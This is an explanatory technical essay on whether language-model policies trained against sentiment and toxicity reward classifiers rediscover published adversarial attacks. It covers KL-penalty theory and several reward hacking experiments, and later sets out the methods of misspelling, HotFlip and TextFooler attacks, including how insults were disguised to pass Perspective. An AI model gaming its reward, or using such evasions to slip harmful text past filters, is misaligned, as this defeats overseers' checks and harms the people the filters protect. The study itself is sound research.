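# Do Policies Optimized Against Text Classifiers Rediscover Known Adversarial Attacks?

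## Reward classifiers, adversarial attacks and the two questions

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text to one of a few categories. Sentiment classifiers separate positive reviews from negative ones, and toxicity classifiers pick out insults, threats and hateful language. People built both mainly to sort human-written text, but since the late 2010s researchers have also used them to train language models. The language model writes text, the classifier scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Here the language model is the *policy*, because it chooses text to earn reward, and the classifier is the *reward classifier*.

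Other researchers attack the same classifiers by looking for small changes, such as a misspelling or a swapped synonym, that turn a negative verdict into a positive one without changing the meaning for a human reader. Attackers and policies both search for text that scores well, and both can find text that does not deserve its score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of how machine learning systems can go wrong, drew this connection when it warned that a reward computed by a neural network may be vulnerable to adversarial examples. It described a learning system as having an "adversarial relationship" with its reward.

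### From a score to a reward

The last step inside a classifier produces one number per category, called a logit; the higher the logit, the more probable the category. Hugging Face's tutorial *Tune GPT2 to generate positive reviews* uses the logit for the positive category, unaltered, as the reward. Its classifier is DistilBERT, a compact neural network with extra training on IMDB movie reviews. For "this movie was really bad!!" the positive-category logit is −2.73. Changing "bad" to "good" raises it to 2.56.

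In each round of training, the program takes the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of 256 real reviews. The policy, here the small language model GPT-2, continues each of them by up to fifteen tokens, and the classifier scores each opening together with its continuation. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then changes the policy's weights slightly, raising the probability of choices that led to better scores than expected and lowering the probability of those that led to worse ones. The policy learns only from the scores, not from any explanation of them. After about 20,000 scored continuations, the mean reward had risen from 0.16 to 1.69.

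Left at that, the method has an obvious weakness, and nearly everyone who uses it adds a penalty. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$$

where $x$ is the opening, $y$ the continuation, $\pi$ the policy, $r$ the reward and $\rho$ the *base model*, a frozen copy of the language model from which training started. The first term is the average score of what the policy writes. The second, the KL penalty, charges the policy for moving away from the base model. To compute the KL divergence, one takes texts the policy has written, divides each text's probability under the policy by its probability under the base model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. At 6 nats, the tutorial's target, a typical text from the policy is about 400 times as probable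 under the policy as under the base model. The coefficient $\beta$ is an exchange rate: at 0.2, the tutorial's starting value, each nat of drift costs a fifth of a point of reward. In practice, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the score usually arrives once, at the end of the text, while the algorithm spreads the KL cost over the tokens. A word that the policy has come to favour and the base model hardly ever uses therefore costs something at the very place where it appears.

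Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) gave the best-known early demonstration of the KL penalty's effect in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. They trained a sentiment classifier on Amazon reviews and had a policy continue passages from novels. The reward was the log odds that the text was positive. Log odds are 0 at an even chance and have no upper limit, so a policy can keep increasing its reward after the classifier is almost certain. Without the penalty, the policy produced nonsensical strings of "easily", "instantly" and "Love this ride", with a mean score of about +8.0, or 99.97% positive. With the penalty, it wrote ordinary sentences. Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the output varied, keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is valid, and keeps the text coherent, which the reward does not measure.

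It is less clear how much protection this gives. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied *reward models*, which learn from human preferences to score responses and can serve as rewards just as classifiers can. In their runs, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It limited how far the policy drifted, but at any given distance from the base model, the text was no better than without the penalty. They cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

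### What an attacker does

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes an adversarial example as a modified input that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to one the attacker chose. A change to an image can be too small to see, but any change to a text is visible. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) therefore proposed that a successful example must fool the model and also meet whichever of four constraints the situation calls for: it keeps the meaning, keeps the grammar, shares most of its characters with the original, and does not look tampered with. In one of their examples, a sentiment classifier correctly marks "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but marks it as positive when "film" is changed to "films". For comparison with policies, an adversarial example here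 means an input that someone has made so that a model scores it wrongly although a person would judge it correctly.

A *white-box* attacker knows the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a text would move the score most. A *black-box* attacker can only submit texts and see the output, which may be a numerical score or just the final label. A policy in training has the same access as a black-box attacker who sees scores.

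The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which an attack produces the wrong score, and it is hard to interpret without knowing the rules the attack had to follow. When Morris and colleagues tightened the meaning and grammar requirements on one synonym-swapping attack, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. The rate also depends on the *attack budget*, which is how many edits or queries the attacker may use. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, allowed up to 512 rounds of editing with 256 candidate texts per round, and showed that smaller budgets made models look more robust than they were. A classifier's *attack robustness* is therefore relative to a stated set of attacks and a stated budget.

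### Editing a text and writing one

An attacker usually begins with a text whose correct label is known. If a review is negative and the attacker's edits preserve its meaning, a positive classification must be wrong. A policy has no original text to preserve, so it can raise its score by writing something that really is positive, which an attacker is not allowed to do. Its only constraint is that its output must remain fairly probable under the base model. These different constraints favor different tricks. Writing "terrib1e" for "terrible" requires an attacker to change only one character, but it may lower the probability of a policy's output too much, because the base model almost never writes the word that way.

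*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) pointed out that an agent is not necessarily free to give its reward model any input it likes, since it has to produce that input through its actions. This could leave a policy with less room than an attacker. The restriction seems real for a robot in front of a camera, but it is much weaker for a language model, whose actions are the text that the classifier scores. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), Zhang, Huo and colleagues dropped the KL penalty that keeps a policy near ordinary language, passed the policy's tokens through a fixed scrambling so that the result was no longer language, and trained on scores alone. Against a leading reward model, the gibberish averaged +43.78, while answers written by GPT-5 averaged +17.48. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42, so the high scores came from particular patterns that training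 had found, not from strangeness alone. This was a deliberate attack, so it shows that a search can find such patterns, not that ordinary training does.

The scale of the search also differs. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, whereas Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million continuations. An attacker can use every query on a single review, while a policy has to learn habits that raise its reward across many different openings.

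Attackers and policies can also differ in intent. An attacker tries to cause an error, but a policy trained this way needs no such aim, because the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an exploit as a valid strategy like any other. Gao and colleagues separated two ways a measure can fail under optimization. In one, optimization moves the text outside the range on which the reward model was trained, and the score stops tracking quality. In the other, the policy actively manipulates the measure, which they judged their 2022 models too weak to do. When Tamber and colleagues call the policy an adversary of the reward model, they are describing the pressure it exerts, and the comparison with attackers does not require the policy to intend an error.

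### Do the exploits match?

The overlap between the two activities raises two questions. Do policies find the same exploits as attackers? And is a classifier that resists attacks also harder to exploit as a reward? A policy that arrives at a published attack without anyone showing it has made a *rediscovery*, but "the same exploit" can mean three different things:

1. **The same string or edit.** The policy writes the very phrase, or makes the very misspelling, that an attacker published.
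2. **The same kind of trick.** Attacker and policy both insert praise that has nothing to do with the subject, say, but in different words.
3. **The same underlying weakness.** Both rely on one fault in the classifier, such as counting positive words without regard to what they describe, even if the texts look nothing alike.

Identical strings are the strongest evidence of rediscovery when the strings are unusual. A match on "love" or "great" is almost no evidence, because these words are positive, so sentiment attacks and sentiment policies will both tend to use them.

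Two exploits can share a weakness that isn't visible in their text. The most direct way to look for it is to repair the classifier against one exploit and see whether the other also stops working. Tamber and colleagues ran this kind of test between attacks on a reward model. Training the model on token swaps chosen with white-box access cut the success rate of those swaps from 95% to 68%. It also cut the success rate of crude character and word edits from 93% to 74%, which suggests that the two attacks have something in common. The same training barely changed the success rate of inserting an irrelevant sentence, which went from 2.3% to 2.0%, although training on inserted sentences reduced it to 0.03%.

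The test can mislead in both directions. A repair that improves the classifier generally may remove two unrelated faults at once, while a repair that covers only the surface form of an attack may leave the underlying fault for a policy to find. The result is most convincing when the repair is narrow and barely changes the classifier's scores on ordinary text.

### Does robustness predict exploitability?

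If a policy trained against a sentiment classifier learns to write gushing reviews, its high score is correct. The gibberish that scored 99.97% positive is an exploit in the strict sense, because the score is wrong about the text's sentiment. Similarly, a policy trained against a toxicity classifier exploits it by finding insults it fails to detect, but not by becoming very polite. If that politeness is useless, it is a reason to criticize the choice of reward, not evidence of an error in the classifier.

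Some cases are hard to categorize. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy with the KL penalty, and one of its continuations, in the middle of a fantasy scene, begins "I love this. I love this whole room." It is readable and certainly positive, but it sounds like a product review, the kind of text the classifier was trained on. Human labelers, asked to choose the most positive and happy continuation, preferred a policy trained on human judgments in 77% of contexts.

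The reward goes up in all of these cases, so a rising reward can't be used to tell them apart. A classifier with high test accuracy can also still be exploited. Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* with Sudoku puzzles written as sequences of digits, whose validity anyone can check. They added a few invalid puzzles that ended in 7 and were labeled "valid" to the classifier's training data, where they made up 0.05% of the total. The classifier still got 99.3% of test cases right. A policy trained against it soon ended about 85% of its puzzles with a 7, and its average reward passed 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, although fewer than 15% of its puzzles were valid at any point in training.

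What exposed the failure was a second measure, independent of the classifier. This is the *gold score*: a better judge of quality, which may be people, a stronger model or, as with Sudoku, a known answer. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model as the gold score and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As a policy optimized against one of the small models, the gold score first rose and then fell, and they read the gap between the two scores as a sign of how far the policy was exploiting the small model. *Exploitability* can be defined in the same spirit:

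$$\text{exploitability at } d \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_d}[\,r\,] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_d}[\,g\,]$$

Here $\pi_d$ is the policy after it has moved a distance $d$ from the base model, measured in KL or in amount of training, and $g$ is the gold score on the same scale as the reward $r$. In the Sudoku case the gap is more than 0.65. Comparisons at equal KL are fair only within one training method, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than drawing many samples and keeping the highest-scoring one.

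Gold scores are also flawed. In a summarization task, labelers working for Ziegler and colleagues preferred the policy's summaries of online posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. The policy was mostly copying sentences from the source, and the researchers suspected that labelers were using copying as a quick check for accuracy. A stronger model used as the judge may share some of the classifier's errors, which would make the measured gap too small.

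*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proved that, if every possible policy is allowed, every non-trivial pair of a reward and a true objective can be hacked. Rewards still differ in how many of their flaws a training run can find in practice, and attack robustness may or may not predict this. An attack success rate measures how often a search finds errors close to given texts, whereas exploitability depends on the texts a policy learns to write. A classifier could fail against almost every attack and still be a usable reward if its errors are in text that the base model almost never produces. It could also withstand every published attack and still reward something no attacker had tried, such as a 7 at the end of a Sudoku.

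## What theory predicts about overlap

Whether a trained policy writes a given exploit depends on how highly the classifier scores it and how often the base model would write it. When training includes a KL penalty, an exact formula describes how these two factors combine.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Fix one opening and consider only its continuations $y$. Suppose that training works perfectly, so that the policy reaches the highest possible value of the objective. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed, this policy gives each text the probability

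$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\rho(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In other words, the best policy is the base model with every text reweighted by the exponential of its score divided by $\beta$.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof. Substituting the formula into the definition of the KL divergence between any policy $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, then multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging, gives

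$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho) \;=\; \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on the policy, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest only when $\pi = \pi^*$. Training with a KL penalty pulls the policy toward this fixed target, and anyone who knows the scores and the base probabilities can work out what that target looks like without training anything.

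Without the penalty, only the average score counts, so the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several texts if they tie. Korbak and colleagues call this *distribution collapse* and stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Repetition alone therefore doesn't show that a policy is exploiting an error in the classifier. Collapse also makes rediscoveries harder to find, because a collapsed policy reveals only one exploit, however many the classifier has. Even if that exploit matches no published attack, the classifier may still be vulnerable to all of them.

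A weak penalty gives limited protection. Dividing the formula for one text by the formula for another removes $Z$:

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\rho(a)}{\rho(b)}\; e^{\,(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that small differences in score become exponential differences in probability, so that with a penalty weight $\beta$ of 0.001 the target distribution is effectively a single solution. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) ran experiments with rewards computed from the model's own confidence, and a weak penalty ($\beta$ of 0.005) delayed the collapse without preventing it. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that diversity kept falling without a penalty, and that a penalty preserved some of it but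 lowered training accuracy.

The ratio also applies when the reward is only the classifier's verdict, 1 for "positive" and 0 for "negative". All accepted texts then have the same score, so they keep their relative probabilities from the base model. Dymetman shows that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the target becomes the base model with every rejected text filtered out. An exploit would make up the same share of the policy's output as it did of the base model's accepted texts, which is very little for most exploits. In practice, a neural network cannot represent the filtered model exactly, and Dymetman argues that a very small $\beta$ then pushes it toward a handful of accepted texts.

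### A worked example

Suppose a sentiment classifier outputs a single logit, equal to the log odds that a text is positive. For some opening, the base model writes ordinary positive text with probability 0.3, and the classifier gives all such text a logit of 3. The base model writes a trigger text with probability one in a million, and the classifier gives it a logit of 12. Let $\beta$ be 0.5.

If the logit is the reward, the trigger's weight relative to ordinary text is

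$$\frac{10^{-6}}{0.3}\times e^{(12-3)/0.5} \approx 219$$

The best policy writes the trigger about 219 times for every ordinary positive text, because the trigger keeps more of its reward after the KL penalty. Always writing a one-in-a-million text incurs a penalty of 13.8 nats, or 6.9 points of reward at this $\beta$, which leaves 5.1 of the trigger's 12 points. Always writing ordinary positive text incurs a penalty of only 0.6 points and leaves 2.4.

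The classifier, its error and the text can stay the same while the reward becomes the probability that the text is positive. The classifier gives ordinary text 0.953 and the trigger 0.999994, so the trigger's advantage shrinks from 9 points to less than 0.05. Its relative weight falls to about four millionths, hardly more than in the base model.

| Reward | $\beta$ | Trigger texts per ordinary positive text |
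|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.5 | 219 |
| Logit | 1 | 0.027 |
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.0000037 |
| Probability | 0.005 | 0.044 |
| Probability | 0.001 | about $10^{15}$ |

As the last row shows, a bounded reward is not safe in itself. When scores run from 0 to 1, no text can become more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as probable as it was under the base model. That cap is 7.4 at a $\beta$ of 0.5, but about 22,000 at 0.1. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by ten, so a value of $\beta$ means little without the scale of the reward.

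Reward scale and base probability therefore determine which attacks can appear in the output of a well-trained policy. The Hugging Face tutorial and Ziegler and colleagues' sentiment experiment use logits and log odds as rewards. At the same $\beta$, these can increase the likelihood of rare exploits far more than probability rewards can.

Some attacks are too improbable under the base model for a policy to favor them, even when the reward is unbounded. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a gradient-based search to find token strings that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored highly. The best string had a log probability of about −1,340 under Llama 2-chat. A policy that wrote it just 1% of the time would diverge from the base model by 13.35 nats and gain about 0.026 points of reward. It would gain far more at the same divergence by favoring the higher-scoring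 texts that the model already writes.

Kwa and colleagues also worked out when a KL penalty fails altogether. Suppose a policy writes texts with an extreme score $t$ in a fraction $c/t$ of cases. Its average reward rises by about $c$, however large $t$ is. Its KL divergence from the base model is roughly $(c/t)\log(c/(tq))$ nats, where $q$ is the base model's probability of writing such a text. If $q$ shrinks more slowly than exponentially as $t$ grows (a *heavy tail*), this divergence approaches zero, so the average reward can rise by any amount with almost no penalty while the rest of the policy's output stays the same. A bounded reward rules out this failure. If the errors and the true quality are independent and both have light tails, weakening the penalty improves true quality. The two reward models they tested looked light-tailed, though they doubted that real errors are independent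 of quality.

### What a policy is able to find

The argument so far assumes perfect training. A real policy learns only from the texts it writes during training, so a text it never writes is never rewarded. If the trigger's probability stayed at one in a million per continuation, it would have about a 2% chance of appearing at least once in the tutorial's 20,000 continuations and about an 86% chance in Ziegler and colleagues' two million.

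Even then, a single appearance changes little. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) analyzed a simplified policy that chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, with no KL penalty, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. The upward push on an outcome's log probability is its current probability multiplied by its advantage, which is its score minus the current average. If the average score is 0, the push in the worked example is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 for ordinary positive text and 0.000012 for the trigger. The push on ordinary text is thus 75,000 times as large, although its score is only a quarter of the trigger's. A run that ends early could therefore produce almost no trigger texts, even where the formula puts the trigger ahead by 219 to 1.

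*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) compares the reward that real training earns with the theoretical maximum at a given KL. In its safety and summarization tasks, PPO and a related algorithm, GRPO, fell clearly short of that maximum, while drawing many samples and keeping the best came close.

A white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the score however improbable the text becomes, so it doesn't depend on this kind of luck. Kwa and colleagues used the gradient to reach a string that no training run would sample.

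The simplified picture is too pessimistic in one respect, because what a language model learns from one text carries over to others. Suppose a trigger has three words, and the base model writes each of them one time in a hundred at that point. The full trigger then appears about once in a million samples. But if the first word alone raises the score, the policy will produce it about once in a hundred samples, learn to write it often, and then have a fair chance of finding the second. The policy can therefore find exploits that raise the score even when incomplete, but will mostly miss those that work only as a whole. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues trained a policy to write, using only scores, is hard to explain unless incomplete patterns already raised the score.

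Theory and experiments elsewhere in reinforcement learning support the sampling limit. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) proved that efficient training requires a base model that already gives the best responses reasonable probability. Without such a model, an algorithm must in the worst case score a fixed fraction of all possible responses. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on reasoning tasks before and after training, allowing up to thousands of attempts per question. One trained model solved 48 questions that its base model never solved, but failed on 175 that the base model did solve. On hard graph-coloring problems, training raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, but the base model also solved all of them when given 2,048 attempts.

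Those results concern correct answers, not exploits. If exploits behave the same way, most of the exploits a policy learns should already appear, at low frequency, in a large sample from the base model. Researchers can check this by searching such a sample for texts that the classifier overrates.

### Why classifiers have errors to find

Policies and attackers will tend to find the same errors if those errors come from regular features of language and are shared by many classifiers, and different errors if each classifier has its own accidental blind spots.

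Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued for regular features. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number. Write the label $\ell$ as +1 or −1. A feature is useful but non-robust if

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell f(y)] > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{y'\in\Delta(y)} \ell f(y')\Big] < 0$$

where $\Delta(y)$ is the set of edited versions of $y$ that an attacker may use. The feature predicts the label on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can turn it against the label. Standard training rewards a classifier for using anything predictive, so it learns such features along with the sturdier ones people rely on.

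Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They altered each image slightly so that a trained classifier mistook it for a different, randomly chosen category, then relabeled the image with that wrong category. To a person, the new training set looks mislabeled. Yet a fresh classifier trained on it correctly classified 63.3% of normal test images, against 95.3% for one trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. When a fixed rule chose the wrong category, so that learning from the visible content would lead to wrong answers on the test images, accuracy was still 43.7%. The alterations must therefore have contained information about the categories. This also explains why an attack on one model often works on another, since both have learned the same fragile but predictive patterns.

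The evidence for text is thinner. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) added a layer to the language model BERT that restricts how much information reaches the final decision, on the assumption that this would filter out non-robust features. On sentences altered by TextFooler, a synonym-swapping attack, the modified model's accuracy was 37.1%, compared with 2.7% for the unmodified model. This result is consistent with Ilyas and colleagues' account, but the layer could also have helped for other reasons.

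Researchers still disagree about the image evidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputed how useful non-robust features are, reasoning that if they were as useful as ordinary ones, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them. Two later papers instead examined *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions and the concepts interfere with one another. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) concluded from toy models and an image classifier that this interference is at least one cause of adversarial examples. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that models with similar training data develop similar interference, so attacks could transfer between them under this account too.

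Ilyas and colleagues allowed for other causes of adversarial examples, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates examples that use non-robust features from *adversarial bugs*, which are blind spots specific to one set of weights. There is no reason to expect a policy trained against one classifier to repeat a bug that an attacker found in another. Training against the average of several classifiers could help tell the two kinds of example apart. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that averaging rewards removes errors that are unbiased across rewards but leaves errors that the rewards share. An exploit that survives averaging therefore probably comes from a common feature of the training data or of how such models learn.

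### Three ways a reward goes wrong

Pang and colleagues start from the data used to train the reward and trace exploits to three causes. Their experiments use small specialized models and rewards that are either classifiers or learned quality scores.

**Label noise.** In the Sudoku experiment with false "valid" labels, the classifier accepted all 1,000 sampled invalid puzzles ending in 7. Only 0.1% of the reference continuations ended in 7, compared with about 85% of the policy's. If the policy initially wrote that ending as rarely as the references did, and the reward lies between 0 and 1, the optimal-policy formula allows this increase only when $\beta$ is below about 0.12. The exploit was one digit long and not especially rare, so the policy was very likely to find it.

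In a **natural spurious correlation**, the labels are right, but an irrelevant pattern accompanies them. In a second Sudoku dataset, 99.9% of the invalid puzzles repeated a number among their last nine digits. The classifier learned to detect repetition and scored 99.9% on its test set. In the first 1,500 steps of training, 92.8% of the policy's non-repeating puzzles were invalid, and these invalid puzzles earned an average reward of 0.983.

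The same thing happened in translation from Chinese to English, with a reward that predicted whether each token was free of errors. Expert annotators had marked 98.3% of ellipses as error-free. After training with a KL coefficient of 0.1, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis, and a standard measure of overlap with human translations never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before training. Another run inserted "conduct" where it made no sense, and a third overused "in accordance with". Because different runs found different exploits of the same kind of reward, a single run is a poor test of whether policies rediscover a particular attack.

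The policy can also cause **covariate shift** by producing outputs of a kind that the reward's training data didn't cover. In a third Sudoku dataset, every puzzle ended in 1. The classifier wrongly accepted 1 of 1,000 invalid puzzles with that ending, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. The policy's reward rose above 0.8 while fewer than 10% of its puzzles were valid.

Pang and colleagues trained a policy to write summaries faithful to every article in a group. The reward came from a classifier whose training data contained no summaries shorter than seven tokens, and more than 90% of the policy's summaries were at most two tokens long. For German-to-English translation, the reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of translation quality whose training data contained almost no highly repetitive text. On long sentences, translations in which over 40% of three-token sequences were repeats scored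 42.7 on average, about the same as the 42.3 for translations with few repeats. Repetition grew during training, even with a large KL penalty.

Natural spurious correlations resemble non-robust features. Both are predictive in the data, so finding them helps an attacker and a policy for the same reason. Covariate shift is different because the pattern predicts nothing in the training data, and the classifier's response to it is accidental. A policy can produce a two-token summary because the base model can stop early, but an attacker who changes a few words of an ordinary summary will not produce one.

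### Predictions for each kind of attack

*Misspellings* should be rare in the output of a sentiment policy with a meaningful KL penalty. The policy can simply write "wonderful", whereas an attacker has to preserve the original meaning and so resorts to "terrib1e". If the base model misspells "terrible" this way once for every 100,000 correct spellings, choosing the misspelling adds 11.5 nats to the KL term, which lowers the reward by almost 6 points at a $\beta$ of 0.5. The exception would be a toxicity policy trained under conditions that favor keeping an insult, such as openings that invite one or a second reward for staying on topic. Disguising the insult may then gain more reward than the KL penalty takes away.

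*Synonym swaps* use ordinary words, which a policy can easily produce, but a policy has no original word to replace. Any overlap should therefore show up in word frequencies. During training, words that attackers often swap in to raise a classifier's score should increase in frequency more than equally positive words that attackers don't use. If both groups increase equally, the policy is probably just becoming more positive.

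Policies are most likely to rediscover attacks that insert words or sentences. A sentence of irrelevant praise, for example, is fluent, can follow many openings, and can raise the reward a little with each word. Policies should rediscover the type of attack more often than its exact wording, because the base model can write praise in many ways.

*Universal triggers* are in one respect a natural fit for a policy, because both depend on something that works across many inputs. The policy should still not find triggers made of rare tokens, but it could find ones made of common words. Changing the reward from a probability to a logit at the same $\beta$ should make rediscovery more likely, with the largest effect on less probable triggers.

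### When robustness should predict exploitability

Monteiro Paes and colleagues' main theorem gives the change in any score, under the best policy, as a covariance over the base model's own texts. Applying it to the reward $r$ and the gold score $g$ and subtracting gives the growth in exploitability:

$$\text{growth in exploitability} \;=\; \mathrm{Cov}_{\rho}\!\left(r-g,\;\frac{e^{r/\beta}}{Z}\right)$$

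The first term inside the brackets is the classifier's error on a text, and the second is the factor by which training multiplies that text's probability. Errors do damage when they occur on texts that the base model can write and that score very high. Since everything on the right-hand side concerns the base model, researchers can estimate the quantity before training. However, their estimate will leave out anything absent from their sample, and a sample of 10,000 texts has only about a 1% chance of containing the one-in-a-million trigger.

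This formula does not include attack success rates, so they should predict exploitability only to the extent that they correlate with its terms. Robustness to attacks that produce fluent, probable text should be a better predictor than robustness to misspellings. The size of the score an attack achieves should also matter more than whether it changes the label. For example, an edit that moves the log odds from −0.1 to 0.1 counts as a successful attack but barely increases a policy's reward.

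The penalty strength $\beta$ should also matter. When $\beta$ is large and the reward is bounded, only errors in fairly common text have much effect, and accuracy on the base model's ordinary output may predict exploitability as well as any attack does. As $\beta$ shrinks, rare and extreme errors dominate, and worst-case searches should become more informative, provided training runs long enough for the policy to find the same errors.

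The expected overlap should also depend on what causes the classifier's errors. A simple attack would have exposed the classifier that was fooled by changing the last digit of an invalid Sudoku to 7, since that is a one-step edit, but no small edit to a normal summary would have exposed the classifier that accepted two-token summaries. Among classifiers whose errors come mainly from covariate shift, robustness to small edits should be a poor predictor of which one a policy will exploit most.

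## Published attacks on sentiment and toxicity classifiers

Nearly all published attacks on text classifiers make small edits to a text that the classifier already labels correctly. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2024) calls these token-modification attacks and divides each one into four parts: a goal (usually a changed label), a set of permitted edits, constraints on the edited text, and a search method. The main families of attack permit different edits, and each kind of edit exploits a different fault in the classifier.

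Many of the results concern BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often turn into a classifier by training it further on labeled text. The reward classifier in the Hugging Face tutorial is DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so it is probably about as vulnerable overall.

### Misspelled and broken words

Perspective is an online service from Google and Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. In February 2017, soon after its release, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues tried to fool it by hand (*Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, 2017). They took nine sample comments from the service's website and altered the insults by doubling or swapping letters, or by putting dots or spaces inside words. They could see only the scores Perspective returned. The original comments scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones between 2% and 20%.

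An alteration that worked in one comment was likely to work in others, so an attacker could build a dictionary of such alterations. Most random or misspelled words received the same score, 34%, which suggests that the model gave a default score to words it did not recognize. Perspective also gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences. "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89%, and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%, so the score depended much more on the insulting word than on whether it was negated.

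By the following year, most of these edits had stopped working. In *All You Need is "Love"*, Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) retested the same altered comments. One that had scored 20% now scored 94%, and only one of the nine scored below 40%. The researchers inferred that Google had updated the model. They then automated the misspellings and tested them on seven hate-speech classifiers from earlier research. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of hateful comments a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A perfect classifier scores 1. Swapping two inner letters in each longer word cut one word-based neural network's F1 score from 0.76 to 0.27, while a simpler classifier that worked on short runs of characters fell only from 0.75 to 0.60.

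Deleting the spaces between words had an even larger effect. The whole comment then becomes one unknown word to a word-based classifier, and all five such classifiers scored 0.01 or less. The two character-based classifiers still scored about 0.55. How a classifier splits up text therefore determines much of its vulnerability to this family of attacks. BERT falls in between, because it breaks rare words into fragments instead of discarding them as unknown.

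A white-box attacker can choose the edits more efficiently. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent a text as a grid of zeros and ones, where $y_i^{(a)} = 1$ means that position $i$ holds character $a$. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, which is high when it gives the correct label a low probability, then replacing $a$ with $b$ changes the loss by approximately

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial y_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial y_i^{(a)}}$$

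One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible replacement at once, whereas a black-box attacker would have to query each replacement separately. To combine several edits, the attacker keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and edits those further. HotFlip had a success rate of 98.16% against a character-based network that sorts news articles by topic. In a related test, it changed about 4% of the characters on average. The changes barely affected human readers' median accuracy, which was 87.49% on the original articles and 85.71% on the altered ones.

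The same method did much worse on sentiment. Ebrahimi and colleagues let it replace whole words, but only with words of similar meaning and the same part of speech, and it fooled a sentiment classifier on 41 sentences, or 2% of those the classifier had labeled correctly. One was a negative review that called "enigma" a good name for a movie "this deliberately obtuse and unapproachable". Changing "good" to "terrific" produced a sentence that a policy could easily write, and the classifier labeled the review positive although it praised only the film's title.

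### Synonym swaps

The best-known attack of this kind is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* It needs only the classifier's scores. In one example, a negative review complains of characters in "contrived situations" who are "totally estranged from reality". After the attack, the situations are "engineered circumstances" and the characters are "fully" estranged, and the classifier labels the review positive. The search works as follows:

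1. Delete each word $w$ in turn and measure its importance, $F(y) - F(y_{\setminus w})$, where $F$ is the score for the correct label and $y_{\setminus w}$ is the text without that word. If the deletion changes the label, the word's importance also includes the rise in the new label's score. Rank the words by importance and skip function words such as "the".
2. For the most important word, list up to 50 close neighbors in a word embedding, which represents words as vectors and places synonyms near one another.
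3. Discard neighbors with a different part of speech, and any that shift the meaning of the sentence too far according to a separate sentence-comparison model.
4. Submit the text to the classifier with each remaining candidate in place. If one or more of them change the label, use the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and stop.
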